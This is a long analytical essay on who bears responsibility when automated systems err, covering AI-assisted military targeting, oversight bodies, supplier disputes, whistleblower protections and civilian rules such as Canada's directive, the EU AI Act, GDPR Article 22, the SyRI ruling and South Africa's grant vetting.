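It seems unfair to blame a reviewer for a mistake they could not have caught, but some philosophers have argued that there may be nobody else to blame either. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can know and control what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame.

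In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that the programmer could not foresee the choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He believed a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The argument correctly describes part of the position of someone who approves an output without the means to check it. The Dutch tax officials who reviewed high-scoring applications had no information about the reasons for the score. They could neither know nor control what the model had done, so it would be unfair to blame them for its errors. (They could still answer for labelling a parent a fraudster over a trivial mistake, which had nothing to do with the model.)

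This doesn't mean nobody was responsible. The officials knew so little because the tax administration had set up the review that way. Robodebt and the Child Benefit checks didn't use machine learning, and the Israeli army set Lavender's threshold. Sparrow's argument is about weapons that act without approval for each target. It would also apply if approval became such a formality that the software in effect made the choice, but then someone would have decided to let that happen.

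### Blaming the nearest person

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take too much of the blame when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In her analogy, an operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

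Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they put such a system into use.

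Elish's idea fits an approver who had no means of checking, but it does not excuse someone who had the means and ignored them. The detective in Robert Dillon's case allegedly did this when he left evidence in Dillon's favour out of his warrant request. The operator is also not always the one blamed. The findings of corruption after Robodebt concerned managers, and no one is publicly known to have been punished for the strike on Minab.

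### The case against relying on approval

Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems seem safe. An agency can praise an algorithm's precision when introducing it and point to the human reviewer when someone complains.

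He would require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the proposed human review works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. On this view, the agency should never have given the reviewing job to a person who approves outputs blindly.

His reading of the evidence is somewhat too bleak. He acknowledges that the Allegheny workers overrode many errors. The cadets, who were tested later, usually resisted wrong advice. His point about prediction is strongest when the reviewer and the algorithm use the same information. A reviewer who can make a phone call or open another database may catch a mistake without predicting better than the algorithm. That supports his main proposal, because an agency would have to show that its reviewers had this additional information.

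### Those who put the system into use

The main reply to the idea of a responsibility gap is that people remain responsible for deciding to use a system, even if they cannot predict everything it does. If a commander knows that about 10% of flags are wrong and orders his staff to act on 1,000 of them unchecked, he can foresee about 100 mistakes without knowing which flags are wrong. If he never asked for the error rate, he is responsible for that choice too.

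Kahn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about military procedures. They write that if the rules tell operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior commanders, not with an operator's bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test called tracing, which checks whether a system's behaviour leads back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An approver with 20 seconds and no file to read fails that test, but the person who set the time limit may pass if they also understood the system.

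Different people can be responsible for different decisions. A commander or agency head sets the pace and the threshold, and a minister can approve a scheme despite warnings. Buyers decide the contract terms, and New York's contract with ShotSpotter set no penalty for false alerts. The maker is responsible for the product's faults and for what it told the customer. A weakness of this division is that each of them can say they relied on the others. *Beyond accuracy* suggests recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

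Moral responsibility also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the harm, even though in most of these cases the people who made the key decisions can be identified, at least by the office they held.

The approver keeps some responsibility too, depending on what they knew. The temporary workers who suspended Child Benefit payments may have believed the travel match was good evidence, since their managers had left the payroll check out of their task. The Israeli officer who called himself a "stamp of approval" knew his check was worthless. He could not have found most of the errors, so he is hardly to blame for missing them, but he did approve strikes he knew he had not checked. How much blame he deserves for that depends partly on whether he could have refused and what would have happened to him if he had. An approval form could at least let reviewers record that they lacked the time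 or information to check a case, so that their superiors could no longer say they did not know. Spanish police must now make a similar record when they cannot provide the protection a woman needs.

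## Checks on military use

A commander who sets the pace of a bombing campaign will answer for its mistakes only if someone else can find out what happened and act on it. The main rules are the laws of war, which apply whether or not officers use software to find targets. Several bodies can enforce these laws, but most of those with access to the targeting files belong to the armed forces that compiled them.

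### The duties of an attacker

The duty of *distinction* allows forces to attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian buildings. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military gain. *Precaution* requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied these duties to Minab within weeks of the strike. It concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school.

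An army owes these duties for each target, so a commander cannot satisfy them by showing that a list is 90% accurate overall. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires forces to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Israel and the United States have not joined this treaty, but the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. An army that sets a threshold for a risk score is deciding how much doubt to accept, and a shortage of targets is not a legal reason to accept more.

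Most of the argument is about the word "feasible", which lawyers usually take to mean practically possible in the circumstances. A unit under fire can check very little, but an air force planning the first day of a war can usually check more because it chooses when to start. If software saves its staff hours of work, they could spend some of those hours on verification, which makes it harder to argue that there was no time.

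### Who can enforce them

| Body | What it can see | Whom it can compel | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Target files, system logs, their own staff | Everyone under their command | They may be judging their own orders |
| Military lawyers | The files that staff bring to them | Nobody | The commander can reject their advice |
| Internal investigators | Classified records and military witnesses | Members of the armed forces | Senior officials control publication |
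| US Congress | What the Pentagon discloses or a committee subpoenas | Officials and companies | Subpoenas usually need the majority party's support |
| US courts | Evidence in the cases they agree to hear | Parties and witnesses | Judges rarely review a choice of target |
| International Criminal Court | Evidence from states, witnesses and public sources | Individuals, if a state arrests them | Many powerful states are not members |

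Commanders can be criminally responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and did nothing to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to software, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If an analyst honestly relied on a mistaken flag from a program, the analyst may not have committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible. The commander is still responsible for his own orders, including an order to skip the checks.

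Military lawyers' influence depends on whether commanders want their advice. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks.

American courts have mostly stayed out of targeting. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear a claim by the owners of a medicine factory in Sudan, destroyed by US missiles, because it considered the president's choice of target a political question. Courts in some other countries have ruled on targeting. In 2022 a Dutch court held that the 2007 bombing of a walled compound in Afghanistan was unlawful, because the state had not produced enough evidence that the compound was a military target. A government that faces that test has a strong reason to keep its targeting records. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs well-founded information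 about each militant it chooses to kill, and that an independent investigation must follow. The officers' account of Lavender is hard to reconcile with that ruling.

The International Criminal Court can try individuals, including heads of government. It has jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine is a member. In November 2024 it issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest, but it has no police of its own. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court cannot currently try anyone for the Minab strike. Iran could accept its jurisdiction retroactively, but that would expose Iranian officials to charges too. The court also generally requires proof of intent and knowledge, so the recklessness the UN mission found might not be enough for a conviction. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states and cannot punish individuals.

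### The civilian harm programme

Internal investigators have the best access, and for a few years the Pentagon gave them more staff. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021 and newspaper investigations of earlier air campaigns, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan in August 2022 for a permanent programme on civilian harm. The programme placed specialists in the commands that plan strikes and set common standards for investigating reported deaths. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train staff. Congress wrote the center into law that December.

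Under Hegseth the Pentagon dismantled most of this programme. Reports citing former staff estimate the cut at about 90%, and Central Command's civilian harm team also shrank by 90%, from ten people to one. Common Dreams reports that Hegseth has expressed disdain for "stupid rules of engagement" designed to limit civilian harm. He argues that such rules keep soldiers from winning. But much of the programme's work was establishing facts, such as which buildings near a target were schools, and an air force gains no military advantage by bombing a school.

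Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that the military should test targeting software for its ability to identify civilians and protected buildings, not only for technical accuracy. The civilian harm specialists would have been the obvious people to design these tests. But even at full strength, their programme had a gap. Airwars found no civilian harm assessment that had examined the technology behind a strike.

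Brian Hudson proposes a stricter rule in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, allow an independent review and publicly explain the system's role. Commanders would object that suspending Maven during a war could endanger troops, and perhaps civilians if staff fell back on worse methods. Limiting the suspension to comparable missions partly answers this objection. After Minab, for example, the military could have stopped using old database entries for buildings in towns while continuing to use Maven against ships.

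### Software that only recommends

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must review each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be illegal. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policies. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review. Some see it as a source of information, like a map. Others see it as part of a method of warfare because it influences whom an army attacks. The second view is stronger for Lavender than for a screen that merely combines satellite images, because officers say they had to treat Lavender's flags almost as orders. A review before first use would also miss later changes, such as officers lowering a threshold or a database going out of date.

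The same problem affects Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs for both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) points out, although officials often cite it as if it did.

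The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon could argue that this exempts Maven, which carries no explosives. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a software-run chain from sensor to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, Maven would be semi-autonomous as long as an officer selects each target, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. But Maven would have to meet the directive's testing rules and use data sources that staff can audit, requirements that might have exposed the false entry for the Minab school.

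A directive is also weaker than a law. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this one does not bind the CIA, which has its own history of drone strikes. An expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can waive or rewrite such policies without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*). In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the latest public version appears to be from January 2023.

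The EU's AI Act excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. EU governments have always kept most control over national security. The law of war already applies, as they can point out, but it contains nothing like the AI Act's duties to keep logs and document how a system works. If a police force adopted a military system, the Act would apply to that use.

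### Congress

Congress can demand answers that a court would not, but its members have known little about how the military uses AI. During the war with Iran, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that this was true even of the committee leaders, who were best placed to ask. The House Democrats who wrote to Hegseth in March also asked whether AI had a part in "making legal determinations", according to Common Dreams' *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?* (2026). Being in the minority, they could not issue subpoenas on their own.

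Witnesses told a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The host appears to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but cannot advance bills. The commission's witness list for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* names five people from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. It includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so members could hear criticism of the systems but not question the people who run them.

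The annual defence bill is a more powerful tool. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version a Senate committee approved in June. It would require that operators can supervise and stop a system and that the military keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. However, the office that would check whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

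The House version leaves more to the Pentagon but is more explicit about decision support. It covers systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A law that combined the House's scope with the Senate's record-keeping would cover Maven. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

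Several proposals go further. One, a bipartisan House bill, would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). At Minab, an officer could have complied by consulting the hand-updated database that held the false record. To catch such an error, the check would need an independent, recent source, whether or not that source uses AI.

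Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that an AI system used for force makes errors no more often than trained people. The total number of errors would still grow with the number of targets, and Just Security reports that Maven allowed the military to process ten times as many targets a day as before. None of the Senate bills Just Security compares specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs. It considers Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* the closest to a definition of meaningful control, because it requires commanders and operators to understand how and where a weapon is operating.

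### Talks at the United Nations

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva for years and met again in March and September 2026. The group works by consensus, so any government can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the group's draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The United States prefers the flexible standard in its own directive, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that states had not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

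The two sessions created no binding limits. The group can only make recommendations to the member states of the convention under which it meets, and there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Even a strict ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover Lavender and Maven, because a person formally approves each strike. Separate UN discussions in June did cover software that helps decide whom to attack and how to weigh civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), but they were informal exchanges of views, not negotiations.

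### Suppliers

A company can switch a system off, which most of these bodies cannot do. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the report it opened a second review, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying it had found evidence to support parts of the report.

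Microsoft acted within weeks, much faster than any court, but only after journalists had investigated. It said it had not looked at the unit's data, so its reviewers relied on the company's own business records, such as accounts and emails. Its other contracts with the Israeli military continued. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, apparently to another provider. Microsoft had no power to stop the surveillance by ending its services to the unit, or to help people the surveillance had already harmed.

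The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about uses that had not yet happened. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Hegseth set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on a Friday, the day before the bombing of Iran began. When the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

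The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how to fight within the law. It told a court that it could not rely on a company that might withdraw service at any time because of "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes. Anthropic argues in its lawsuits that the government illegally retaliated against it.

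The worry about withdrawal is reasonable, since troops could be in danger if a system stopped working during an operation. It is a reason to negotiate a notice period or choose another supplier, but it does not obviously make a company with stated limits a security threat. Anthropic's argument also has a weakness, because a private company's limits can change with its management or commercial interests, and the public has no vote on them.

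Courts have split over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. The Pentagon made two under different laws, so the company had to sue in two places, Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief. A judge in California blocked one in March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, which left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the company won again in August, that an appeal was expected and that the Washington case was still open. In early September a senior Pentagon official said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The designation before the Washington court would explain his statement.

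Neither of Anthropic's limits covers the uses in this history that caused the most concern. Claude suggested and ranked targets in Iran, but people approved them, so the weapons were not fully autonomous. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. It signed a contract with OpenAI, and its AI chief swore in a June court filing that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, as Just Security reports.

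Suppliers may soon have less power to object. Trump's June memorandum calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Under such a contract, an American company that discovered government misuse could not do what Microsoft did without the government's approval.

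### Reporting misuse from inside

The soldiers and intelligence officers who operate the system are the people most likely to notice misuse. American service members may report a violation of law to their commanders, an inspector general or a member of Congress, and their superiors are not allowed to punish them for it. If a superior punishes them anyway, an inspector general can investigate and a military board can correct their records, but they cannot sue for damages. They may share classified details only with people cleared to receive them.

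Employees of intelligence agencies have a narrower route. They can take an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law defines an urgent concern as a serious problem, abuse or breach of the law, and excludes differences of opinion about policy. An analyst's report that officers were faking their checks would probably qualify. The inspector general might treat a complaint that the threshold was too low, or that 20 seconds was too short for a check, as a difference of opinion about policy.

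These protections also depend on inspectors general whom staff can trust. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. That September, Hegseth announced changes to the complaints system and promised "no more anonymous complaints". He said he wanted to stop frivolous complaints from ruining careers. That can happen, but anonymity matters most to junior officers complaining about the person who writes their evaluations.

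None of this protects anyone who goes to the press. The Espionage Act, the main American law on leaks of defence secrets, has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, including figures on how many of the people killed in one Afghan campaign were not the intended targets. In 2021, a court sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

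Israeli soldiers can complain to their commanders or to military prosecutors, but they commit a crime if they give secrets to a journalist. Anat Kamm copied about 2,000 military documents during her service and passed them to a reporter, whose article said that the army had planned killings in breach of the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling. She received a prison sentence of four and a half years, which the Supreme Court later reduced to three and a half.

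## Checks on civilian use

Civilian agencies answer to more outsiders than armies do. Courts can order a benefits office to produce its files, auditors can inspect them, and a person whose payment has stopped can usually appeal. Most of these checks come after the harm. Governments have added rules that apply earlier, but agencies often assess their own systems, and some of the strictest rules are not yet in force.

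### Before an agency uses a system

Canada has one of the oldest rules on impact assessments. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, a federal department must fill in a questionnaire before it uses software to make, or help make, an administrative decision. The questions include how vulnerable the affected people are and whether the effects can be reversed. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and the department must publish the result. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

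A department can lower a system's score by promising safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the marks available for them, the form deducts 15%. A system that starts at 55% of the maximum score then drops from the third level to the second, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department answers the questions itself.

By April 2024, researchers at Western University had listed 303 automated tools in the Canadian government, which had published only 18 assessments. Many of the tools didn't need one, because the directive excludes older systems and tools that play no part in administrative decisions. The gap therefore doesn't show how often departments broke the directive.

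*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets a similar rule, with a deadline, for US agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, safety or access to services, whether or not a human approves those decisions. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback and offer appeals "when appropriate".

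The memo also covers products whose code or data the agency cannot see. The agency can query the product and check the answers, or send the vendor test data and get the results back. The first method is safer, because a vendor that runs the test has an interest in a good result.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what some had done by shortly after the deadline.

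| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; has one high-impact system |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 systems in use; had retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact system |
| State | Listed no appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact systems |
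| Energy | Reclassified both deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services | Had not published an updated list |

Agencies could avoid the duties by reclassifying a system, but reclassification can also be correct. The Energy Department's two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant unlikely to be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

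An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. FedScoop found almost no waivers. The Energy Department had one, for a tool that searches documents. The small number of waivers is a good sign only if agencies without them either comply or switch their systems off. Homeland Security, for example, had published no update on Mobile Fortify, its face-scanning app, which counts as high-impact. The department was partly shut down at the time, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

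The memo creates no rights for the public, so a person the app misidentifies cannot use it to sue over a missing assessment. It also exempts national security systems, small pilots and software that only follows human-written rules. The last exemption would cover an American version of Robodebt.

Britain relies more on public disclosure. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Other public bodies, such as councils and police forces, mostly do not have to. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages them to publish, and it allows any body to withhold details that could harm law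 enforcement or help people cheat.

The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that central bodies published 26 records in the months before May 2025, and devolved and local bodies published 10. They covered the supercomputer behind the weather forecast as well as a tool that picks garages for inspection. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* puts the total at 125 by about April 2026 and reports that departments met a target to record every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. But the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and outsiders cannot tell which tools a department failed to identify.

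It is also unclear how much the records help. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions a March 2026 evaluation of their effect on public understanding and trust but gives no results. Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement on their use of AI. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that researchers found many of these statements uninformative or difficult to locate.

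### Europe's postponed duties

As written, the EU's AI Act goes further than any of these rules. Its high-risk category covers most AI that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, examine asylum claims or assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim. Public bodies using these systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register their use, keep logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to overrule the system. People affected will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Police and immigration agencies will register their systems in a section of the register that the public cannot see.

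These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They will also not cover some systems that seem obvious candidates. VioGén, for example, assesses the risk to crime victims, but its fixed statistical scoring may not count as AI under the Act.

The limits on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025. Police may scan faces in public places only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. To use these exceptions, a country must pass a law, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. London's police, who also look for people under court-imposed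 conditions, could not run their current operation under these rules.

In March 2025 Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Civil liberties groups said this broke the EU AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on when police compare the faces, because the Act sets looser rules for searches of recorded footage than for live identification.

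The European Commission defended the postponement by saying that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Governments also argue that heavy duties delay useful systems. Vought tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to keep precautions proportionate to the risk. Some of the high-impact systems at Veterans Affairs, for example, help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. If such a tool finds cancers that doctors miss, each month that paperwork delays it harms patients.

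The argument is weaker for systems that take something away from people. HMRC saved little time by dropping the payroll check from its Child Benefit scheme, since it then had to suspend the scheme for months. A policy analyst told FedScoop that the Trump administration kept many of the safeguards in the Biden-era memo it replaced, which suggests that even critics of bureaucracy find many of them worthwhile.

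### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known European safeguard at the moment of decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court had never interpreted the article before.

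The case began when a lender refused a German woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only lenders made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, she would have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

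The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judgment sets no percentage, so it is unclear how often officials must depart from a score before it stops counting as a decision.

Its reasoning could apply to public bodies too. The Dutch tax administration's childcare benefits model would probably have met the test, because a flag stopped payments before anyone had investigated the case. Spanish police rarely depart from VioGén's scores, which also looks like strong reliance. However, police data falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

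Article 22 still allows a government to authorise automated decisions by law, provided that the law includes safeguards. At a minimum, people must have the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to challenge the decision.

In February 2025 the Court clarified the right to an explanation in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month contract by a phone company. It ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to a court or regulator, which decides what the person affected may see.

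Britain, which is no longer bound by these judgments, has loosened its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the ban now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An agency may automate any other significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Ministers presented the change as a way to make useful automation easier.

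The Act does make one improvement by counting a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards by having someone click a button. Under the new test, a court could ask what HMRC's staff added when they suspended Child Benefit payments with little evidence except a data match. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

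American federal rules on notifying people about the use of AI are weak. None of the seven practices in Vought's memo requires an agency to tell people that AI influenced a decision about them. The memo it replaced required this for many harmful decisions.

### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The records included data on work, housing, debts and benefits. An agency could use a flag from SyRI to open an investigation, but the flag did not stop anyone's payments. Agencies had used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

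Civil liberties groups and a trade union argued that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, saying people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But without the model, the court could not check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated, and people did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them. The court ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life. The government did not appeal.

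The claimants won without proving that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. This matters because the people who could have supplied that proof often didn't know they had been flagged. The government also refused to explain the model, and so lost its best chance to defend it. The ruling covered only the law behind SyRI, so other agencies could keep using their own systems.

### South Africa's automated vetting

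The South African case concerned a much larger group, adults who could not support themselves. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for them in 2020. It pays R370 a month, about $23, and the income limit is R624. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes two automated checks. One compares applicants with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. The other asks banks how much money each applicant received that month. Both appear to be data matches with fixed rules, not machine learning. Commercial banks carry out the income check under contract, according to *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (May, 2026), so private companies supply much of the evidence for a public decision.

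The bank check treated any deposit as income. Suppose a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The deposit is above R624, so the software rejects her, although none of the money is hers to live on. It could make the same mistake with a loan. The databases were also out of date and listed people as workers or students after they had stopped working or studying.

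An appeal could not correct these errors because the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The woman could not have produced a letter from her brother, for example. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

The Treasury said the checks protected against fraud in a scheme too large to assess applicants individually, and that no other method could verify income as reliably. Judge Twala accepted that the risk of abuse was serious. But the social security agency had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports, and he concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money. In January 2025 he found both checks unfair and unreasonable. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) adds that he required the government to let people submit new evidence on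 appeal.

The number of people the software wrongly rejected is unclear. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes a steep fall in successful applicants to the new digital process. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. But the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that April and ended other ways of applying, so the automated checks were only one possible cause. The claimants cited an estimate by university researchers that the system had falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The estimate relied on assumptions about outdated employment data, not on a count of actual cases.

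The government appealed. Roberts (2026) reports the claimants' figures, which put the error rate in the databases at 33% and the rejection rate for appeals at 99%. People could not submit the evidence needed to overturn the original decisions, so the high rejection rate does not show that those decisions were right.

At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Better checks would account for only part of this. About 8 million people now receive the grant, which costs roughly R36 billion a year. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people the government considered poor enough would cost about R81 billion a year. The rest presumably comes from the order's increases to the grant and the income limit. The Treasury also argues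 that Twala mistook a temporary grant for general poverty relief, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

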